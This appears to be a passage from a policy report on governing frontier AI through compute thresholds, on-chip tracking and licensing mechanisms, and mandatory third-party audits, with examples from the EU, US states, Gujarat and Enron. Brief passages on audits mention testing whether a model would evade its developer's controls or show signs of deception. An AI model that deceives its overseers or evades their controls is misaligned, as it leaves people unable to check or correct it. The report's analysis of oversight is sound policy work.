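Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission had asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety measures and was reviewing their answers. The requests did not mean that it had found violations.

California's law has two tiers, as shown in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a basic report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, including the extent to which outside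 evaluators took part, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

New York copied most of this in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), but gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), a small sum for a company that spends billions on chips.

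Neither state requires developers to ask permission before a large training run. Crossing the threshold brings paperwork and scrutiny, which may delay a release slightly but don't pause development.

### Reports from cloud providers

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider knows how many it used and for how long, so the provider can estimate the size of a training run without seeing the data or the model. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to identify customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks have to identify their customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a later version in which providers would also keep records, verify what customers report and help enforce the rules.

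President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

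The November 2026 rule on rented computing power doesn't fill this gap, because it is an export control aimed at companies from restricted countries, not a general register of large training runs.

### How fast a threshold erodes

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, the time for the requirement to fall tenfold is

years = log(10) ÷ log(g)

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

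| Efficiency gain per year | Needed after one year | Years until 10²⁵ is enough | Years until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The lowest rate is close to the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their 95 per cent interval ran from five to 14 months, or roughly 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

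More recent estimates based on test scores put efficiency gains at about 6- to 16-fold a year. These estimates include gains that those based on text prediction partly miss, such as better later-stage training and the use of stronger models' outputs. But they are less reliable, because leading companies rarely disclose their training compute and developers can prepare models for well-known tests.

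Comparing two well-known models gives a rough check. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimate) and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used less than a sixth of the compute, which implies that training efficiency improved almost threefold per year. The true gain was larger, since DeepSeek-V3 was clearly the better model. It nevertheless falls below the EU's threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds.

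A single yearly rate may not describe this progress well. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains up to 2023 came from changes that help much more at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They concluded that small models improved far more slowly than usually estimated. If that continues, dangerous capabilities will reach small developers later than the table suggests.

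A fixed threshold can also cover too many models while still missing dangerous ones. As computing gets cheaper, more developers exceed it with models that are no longer remarkable. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025.

### Deciding what to count

Lawmakers also have to define training compute, which is harder than it looks from the formula. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list difficult cases. A developer may use one model to write training material for another. A run may fail and restart from an earlier point. A future model may keep learning after release, so almost everything it does might count as training.

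California and New York count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward their thresholds, along with the original training run. This matters because the later stages take 10 to 20 per cent of the total, according to industry estimates reported by Ball and Ramakrishnan. When a developer distils a smaller model from a larger one, the EU's guidelines count the larger model's compute as well, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

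*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that an industry group's recommendations leave out the larger model, so two regulators could reach very different compute totals for the same model. It suggests that policymakers may do better to regulate developers or families of models.

### Compute spent when a model runs

None of these thresholds counts inference, the compute used to run a finished model. This omission became hard to ignore in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did better on many tasks when it had longer to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that the smaller o1-mini almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, though it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

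The size of this gap is uncertain. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference takes about four times as much compute as training, but that ratio describes how compute is divided and doesn't measure how much capability the extra inference adds. In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that for many tasks, 10 to 100 times more inference compute could make up for about ten times less training compute. On that estimate, a model from a 10²⁵ FLOP run could sometimes match one from a 10²⁶ run, but each answer would take 10 to 100 times as much compute. Someone might use that much for a single important task. Offering it to millions of people would take a very large number of chips, which regulators could notice.

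*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a measure that adds the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with its own weight. This measure would be awkward to use in law, because the right weights differ between tasks and the developer may not know how long each customer will let the model run.

Ansari looks instead at controls on the services that run models. He judges that 15 of 20 possible controls could build on technology already in commercial use, but he thinks none of the 20 would be adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Controls on commercial services are also much less effective when people run a model on their own machines.

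### Training spread over many sites

Companies already divide training runs between several data centres for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of electricity in one place. The laws count all the operations wherever they take place, so dividing a run does not exempt it. But it does make the run harder to detect, because a government looking for one enormous building might overlook many smaller ones.

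The simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* suggest that training runs spread across many sites could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in one proposed international agreement, though they become less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest actual projects training over the ordinary internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs, although they were growing faster. For now, distributed training is a bigger problem for a treaty meant to catch secret training than for laws that cover well-known companies.

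### Open-weight models

A law can require tests before a developer releases a model's weights, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Developers already release the weights of models above the EU's compute threshold. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download. The AI Act exempts some open models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk.

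The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the lag is generally similar for other skills, people may be able to download a model with a dangerous skill within a year of the skill's first appearance. They can also alter the model, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. This is the most serious of the three gaps, because no later change to the law can close it for a model that has already been released.

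### What a threshold still buys

Defenders of thresholds reply that new capabilities still tend to appear first in models that take a great deal of compute. Efficiency gains help the largest developers too, and these developers usually use the saved compute to build better models. The threshold then gives the government a warning period when only developers it already watches have the capability.

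If a dangerous skill first appears in a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer who stays below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP needs a tenfold efficiency gain to match it. At the rates in the table, that gives a warning period of 0.8 to 2.1 years. If the skill first appears at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the warning period is only about three to eight months. A lower threshold gives a longer warning but covers more developers. The warning period ends immediately if the model is stolen or openly released.

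A compute threshold gives a government useful warning only if the notice arrives in time. EU developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this duty can apply while they are still planning the training run. California gets its main report when a model is released, although large developers' summaries of internal risks may arrive earlier.

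The premise that frontier models need the most compute is weaker than it was. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would put it below California's threshold. A threshold set a little below the expected frontier can therefore miss important models, though the largest training runs may still matter.

### Revising the number

The Commission can change the EU's threshold or add other measures by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. California's definitions are harder to change. A state department must review them every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions, but lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a California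 State Assembly analysis. New York's new AI office can recommend updates in yearly reports from 2028.

Revising the threshold is hard because regulators have reasons both to lower it and to raise it. To keep covering a fixed dangerous capability while efficiency triples every year, California would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁶ to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP within four years. DeepSeek put the cost of the chips for V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, so a run at the lowered threshold would cost around $2 million at the same prices. The law would then cover many small companies and some universities. To keep covering only the frontier, California would have to raise the threshold instead.

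The Center for Data Innovation therefore wants Congress to commission a definition based on capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a good objection to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger. If the law applied to developers only once they found such a capability, they would have a reason not to look for one.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers and exempt small firms, whatever models they build. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this test to need fewer updates, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do.

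The approach also covers dangers that a model's training compute doesn't reveal. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important training method, hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Under this approach, the developer could report on all its work at regular intervals, without arguing about which update counts as a new model.

Companies might try to split their spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit they have no good answer for a world in which companies well behind the frontier can build models that help people make biological weapons, but they think a law for the largest developers would still be necessary in that world.

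The revenue tests in California and New York are a partial step, but revenue is a poor measure of how much research a developer does. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product would escape the heavier duties. Anthropic has proposed a mixed test that avoids this problem, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It would cover developers that train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic also wants a yearly review and an eventual move to capability tests.

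A test that combines compute with spending seems better than compute alone. The spending requirement exempts small developers, so a government can set the compute threshold low enough to allow for several years of efficiency gains. The test still doesn't cover a small company that reproduces a dangerous model cheaply, and in that case the larger developers can only provide a warning.

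## Controls built into AI chips

Compute thresholds rely mostly on figures that developers report, and export controls do little to show where a chip goes after its first sale. Some engineers want to build chips that supply this information. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip that reports or limits how or where the chip is used. Location checks, usage meters and software checks only give a regulator information, while expiring licences and limits on links between chips restrict what the owner can do. A chip can shut off when its licence expires.

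### Proving which chip is answering

A report from a chip is of little use unless the chip can prove its identity. The manufacturer therefore gives each chip a secret cryptographic key. To check a chip, a server sends it a new random number, and the chip uses its key to turn the number into a signature that the server can verify. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the key, and old replies don't work because the number is new each time.

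Nvidia's H100 already has most of what this requires. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at the factory, and the chip checks that its firmware (its basic software) has a valid signature before starting. Nvidia designed these features so that customers could trust rented cloud machines. They offer little protection against an owner who physically attacks the chip. Anyone who extracted the key from a smuggled chip could use it to impersonate that chip from another country.

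### Location verification

A server at a known place can use the same exchange to limit where a chip might be. It sends the random number, times the reply and calculates

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the chip's reply reaches the server in 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km in a millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km.

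The result is only a maximum distance, because a detour, a congested network or the chip's own computation can also delay the reply. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds. At fibre speed the chip is within 400 km, and even at the speed of light it is within 600 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shanghai, but it could also be in Singapore on a slow connection. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove where the chip is, but it gives the regulator a reason to ask.

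Using several servers narrows down where the chip could be, since it has to be within range of all of them. It is still hard to tell which side of a nearby border a chip is on. A data centre 50 km from China would have to reply to a server next to it within half a millisecond to prove that it was outside the country, and the chip's own processing could take longer than that.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes software that estimates a chip's most likely position from typical internet delays. This is more precise than a distance limit based on the speed of light, but easier to fool. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that a smuggler with a fast private line could make a distant chip seem closer than it is. This wouldn't work against the speed-of-light limit, because no line can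 carry a signal faster than light. A smuggler could still take over one of the servers or steal a chip's key.

The method also fails for offline chips. It misses chips diverted in transit, because a chip in a crate or warehouse cannot respond, and someone can run a stolen chip without ever connecting it to the internet. A regulator would notice the missing responses only if it had a register of the chips that should be responding.

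Location checks are cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates the total cost at less than $1 million over several years, while Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Both estimates rely on the same earlier study, by Brass and Aarne, and neither source explains the difference. At around $30,000 a chip, even the highest yearly estimate equals the price of about 400 chips.

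The check doesn't have to reveal much, either. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the chip itself contacts the server, measures the delay and then certifies only that it is in an allowed area, typically a country. The chip need not be identifiable to the server.

### Usage metering

A meter counts the arithmetic operations a chip performs and produces a signed total. A regulator could compare these totals with the training compute a developer reports. The H100 already counts operations, but Nvidia added the counters to find faults, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

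Engineers have proposed two sturdier designs. One scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. The blocks would use at most 400 million transistors in total, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The other design, called FlexHEG, puts a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. This processor monitors every instruction and data transfer, and wipes its secrets if anyone breaks into the enclosure. Nobody has yet manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack, and nobody has published figures on how much the second processor would slow the AI chip.

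Even an accurate meter measures only how much a chip computed, not for what purpose. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a chip performs about 10²¹ operations in 29 days, whether it is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would appear as 100,000 separate readings of 10²¹, so the regulator would also have to find out which chips worked together.

### Attestation of software

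Attestation lets a developer prove which program a chip ran. A protected part of the chip computes a fingerprint of the program, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs the fingerprint, and a regulator compares it with the fingerprints of programs it has approved. A developer could use this to prove that it had run a particular safety test, without handing over the model's weights.

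The fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless, so someone still has to examine the program beforehand. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips at once, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Nvidia's protected mode on the H100 did not cover work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. Researchers have also repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's protected area for ordinary processors, and an attacker can sometimes work out secrets by measuring how much power a chip draws.

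Another approach is to check the training itself. The chips regularly save snapshots of the weights and record a fingerprint of each. An inspector reruns a few short stretches of training and checks that each leads from one snapshot to the next. This would show that the declared model came from the declared amount of computing, but no one has made the method both provably secure and efficient enough for a frontier run.

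### Licences that expire

An expiring licence is a signed message that lets a chip run until a certain date or for a certain number of operations. The chip checks the signature and deducts its work from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. In one scheme described by the research organisation RAND, it slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel has used the same basic idea to sell processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

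A regulator with this power could stop a smuggled chip without finding it, by refusing to renew its licence. The chip would run until it used up its allowance, which at 10²¹ operations could take up to a month of constant use after the last renewal. A smaller allowance would stop smuggled chips sooner, but a fault in the licensing system would also shut down honest customers sooner.

The owner has physical access to the chip and can take their time attacking it, for example by reusing an old licence or disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks a signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that a chip doesn't have to withstand every attack.

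- Companies trying to avoid a rule would mostly look for software flaws, which signed firmware can largely prevent.
- Well-funded criminals could attack some chips physically, so the protection has to make evasion more expensive than compliance.
- A state could alter individual circuits in a specialist laboratory, but hardly in thousands of chips. Its better option would be to plant a weakness during design or manufacture. Against states, the aim is that tampering should leave traces for inspectors to find.

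This standard seems sensible, but it is harder to meet than some designs suggest. According to the paper, a block of 40,000 transistors probably lacks room for the defences that payment card makers have learned to include.

### Limits on linking chips

Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A chip could allow full-speed connections only to a fixed group of authorised chips, often called a pod, and restrict all others. One proposal, which came out of a request for comment by the US export control bureau, would limit connections outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second. The owner could still run finished models but would struggle to build a large training cluster from small batches of chips.

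Better training methods weaken this limit. Suppose two pods must exchange 200 gigabytes of model weights over a connection of 1 gigabyte a second. Each exchange takes 200 seconds, so if the pods exchange weights after every 10 seconds of computing, they spend 95 per cent of their time waiting. The volunteers who trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, the same pods would wait about 8 per cent of the time. Developers have so far shown that such methods work for models with around 10 billion weights, and it is unclear whether they would work as well for frontier models. Even so, a chip designer would risk spending years on a limit that better algorithms get round.

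### What is ready, and how long the rest would take

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Mechanisms with the top rating have working systems or prototypes. Those rated "near-term" need engineering but no basic research, those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and those rated "speculative" are only concepts.

| Mechanism | What it produces | Can it stop a chip? | Rating |
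|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A maximum distance from a known server | No | Near-term in software, requires R&D for strong protection against tampering |
| Usage metering | A count of operations | Only if someone adds a cap | Requires R&D |
| Attestation of software | A signed fingerprint of the program | No | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences | Permission to keep running | Yes | Requires R&D, and speculative politically if a foreign power could refuse renewal |
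| Limits on links | Slower connections outside a group | No, but they restrict clusters | Speculative |

None of these five has the top rating. The methods that work today, such as cloud billing records, inspections and electricity readings, all operate outside the chip. The ratings are one author's judgement based on published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they have disclosed.

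The paper cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. The paper projects that chip manufacture will remain concentrated enough for governments to impose such features until about 2036 in its optimistic case and about 2032 in its pessimistic one, which is slightly too early for even the fastest programme.

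Four years may be too long for the second stage. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing as fast as it has since 2022, chips made under a new requirement would provide about 90 per cent of the total after two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says only that replacement takes more than a year. But the older chips would remain, and there are enough of them for many frontier training runs. Adding controls to them depends on finding them through owners' reports, whistleblowers and intelligence. Location checks avoid much of this delay because recent chips need only new software to support them.

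### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced AI chips that American companies export. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. By early December it was set to go into the annual defence act with few changes, Eastland reports, but it was not yet law.

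Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains that the bill, as drafted, would let chipmakers choose among inspections, sworn statements and timed signals from the chip. The signals are the hardest of the three to evade. Avellar and Grunewald use the Super Micro case to show how inspections can fail. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a data centre with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant while inspectors looked round. Timed signals would have exposed the dummies, because they had no chips to send the signals.

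In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that they could of course track chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but in December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that can show which country a chip is in.

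On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of the world's stock. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays.

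Fleet Intelligence is not fully a built-in control. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes a small program on the customer's own servers that sends data to a service run by Nvidia, which customers can use to show that they comply. It has no remote off switch. A smuggler can choose not to install the program, so its effectiveness depends largely on what Nvidia does about chips that never report. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the company has disclosed no penalties.

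The Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before operating.

### Do such features make chips less secure?

In August 2025, Nvidia wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since customers who suspect that Washington can track or disable Nvidia's chips have a reason to buy from Huawei instead. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor. Vietnam Star adds that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against fitting tracking features.

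The designers of these mechanisms address the concern about back doors fairly well for location checks. Such a check can be public and documented, with no hidden entrance. It uses keys already in the chip and only requires the chip to respond to a random number, so it gives outsiders no control over the customer's work. For more elaborate mechanisms, the designers recommend security processors with open-source designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. These designs can still contain mistakes, but anyone can examine them for flaws.

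Nvidia's objection is much stronger against an off switch. If a criminal or a hostile state got control of the licensing system, it could stop every chip that depended on it, including those running software for hospitals or banks. Publishing the design would not remove this danger, which comes from the power to refuse a licence.

The designers' main reply is to divide that power, which would also make it harder for one government to abuse. In one version, a licence is valid only if all or most of a group of governments have signed it. If five governments must all sign, a thief needs five keys to license a forbidden chip, but one government can stop every chip by refusing or losing its key. If any three of the five are enough, the chips keep running when two signatures are missing, but a thief needs only three keys. Nobody has built a prototype of shared control or settled what should happen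 when a government doesn't answer in time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the idea as speculative.

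## Mandatory audits of frontier developers

Data from a chip can show how much computing it did, and perhaps which program it ran, but not whether the resulting model could help someone make a virus or would evade its developer's controls. To find that out, people have to test the model and examine how the company handles it. In an audit, someone independent of the developer does this and compares the findings with a stated standard. AI companies have invited outsiders to do parts of this work for several years, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to make audits compulsory, starting in 2028.

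### From choosing the auditor to stopping a model

In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers.

How much the auditor can find out then depends on access.

- An auditor with queries only sends prompts to the model and reads the answers, much as a customer would. This can prove that a model has a dangerous skill. It can't prove that a skill is absent, because safeguards may hide it or the auditor may not have hit on the right prompt.
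- Access to model internals covers the weights, the versions saved during training and a copy without safeguards. The auditor can train that copy a little further to see whether a hidden skill appears, or examine the calculations inside the model for signs of deception.
- Staff and records include incident logs, unpublished test results and the engineers who know where the problems are. An auditor needs these to tell whether a company follows its own rules.

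The auditor also needs a standard. A fixed limit, like the maximum emissions from a chimney, would allow a clear pass or fail, but few such limits exist for AI. Most AI audits check whether a company follows a safety plan that it wrote itself, or whether its argument that a model is safe is sound. A company with a vague plan can easily pass the first kind of check.

Finally, someone has to read an audit's findings and be able to act on them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) had access to unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It published this conclusion on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model the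 argument covered. METR could criticise the company in public, which many auditors cannot, but nobody had the job of deciding whether the model should stay on sale.

### What happens when factories hire their own auditors

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested different rules in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, and put about half of them, chosen at random, under the new rules for two years.

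1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the factory no longer controlled the money.
3. Engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly when the factory wasn't paying them.

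The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if readings follow a bell curve. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The trial changed several things together, so legislators can't use it to work out how much random assignment would achieve without the rechecks, or the rechecks without random assignment.

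The same problem can affect a prestigious auditor. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while Enron hid debts in partnerships that it controlled. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. A specialist at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's accounting lost his role in overseeing it after Enron complained. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and by creating a board to inspect auditors.

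Most of the Gujarat rules could apply to AI. A central pool could be funded, since a levy of 0.1 per cent on a developer with revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year. By comparison, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Rechecking audits is harder, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a safety argument is convincing, whereas an engineer who measures a chimney again should get nearly the same number. But a second team could at least rerun a sample of the tests on the same version of a model, or check whether the developer reported its incidents on time.

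### The European Union and Illinois

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, require access to a model and its source code, and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

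The EU AI Act requires developers of models above its compute threshold to test the models themselves, but it doesn't require a yearly audit by an outsider. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Commission can remove a model from sale in Europe, but it depends largely on the developer's own documents to know when it should. It also can't restrict what the developer sells elsewhere.

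Illinois requires routine audits but does not provide the power to remove a model. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. These companies must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same dates).

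The Illinois law addresses some of the weaknesses that ruined the old system in Gujarat. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publication of the report. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must be given all necessary materials but has to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, however.

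The standard is also narrow. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor examines compliance with the Illinois law. Much of that law requires a developer to write, publish and follow its own plan for catastrophic risks. An auditor can report that a company broke its plan, but may have little to say about whether the plan was good. Breaking the law can bring civil penalties, but private citizens cannot sue under it. The legislature's summary of the bill mentions no power to stop a model.

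The start date is also a weakness, because if the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow more than ninefold between December 2026 and January 2028.

### California, New York and Congress

California and New York make large developers disclose the role of outside evaluators in their risk assessments, but neither state requires a developer to use one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments removed this ban.

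Two California bills from 2025 addressed the supply of auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be optional, but certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models. This gives companies a reason to seek certification and to look for the least demanding certifier. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct, but would not require anyone to commission an audit.

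The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would require large developers to retain "independent verification organizations" that the federal government licenses and oversees, according to DLA Piper. Virginia has passed a law requiring officials to study whether such a system would work. Licensing lets a regulator put lenient auditors out of business, but an auditor that depends on one or two rich clients may still worry more about losing those clients.

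### The White House Accord and the aviation model

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the Accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord is voluntary, and Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Ignoring it would break no law, but it would break a public promise to the president, which may deter companies from ignoring it while he cares about the subject.

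Anthropic had asked for binding rules three months earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify before they can carry airline passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

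Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the accompanying legislative proposal, is slightly milder. It would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. It would also let the government "block or deter" dangerous deployments with fines that rise with global revenue. A fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company expects to earn by releasing the model anyway.

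The comparison with aircraft helps explain who decides, but it makes testing models sound easier than it is. Aviation engineers know how much load a wing must carry and can bend a sample until it breaks, but nobody has an equivalent number for how hard a model must be to misuse.

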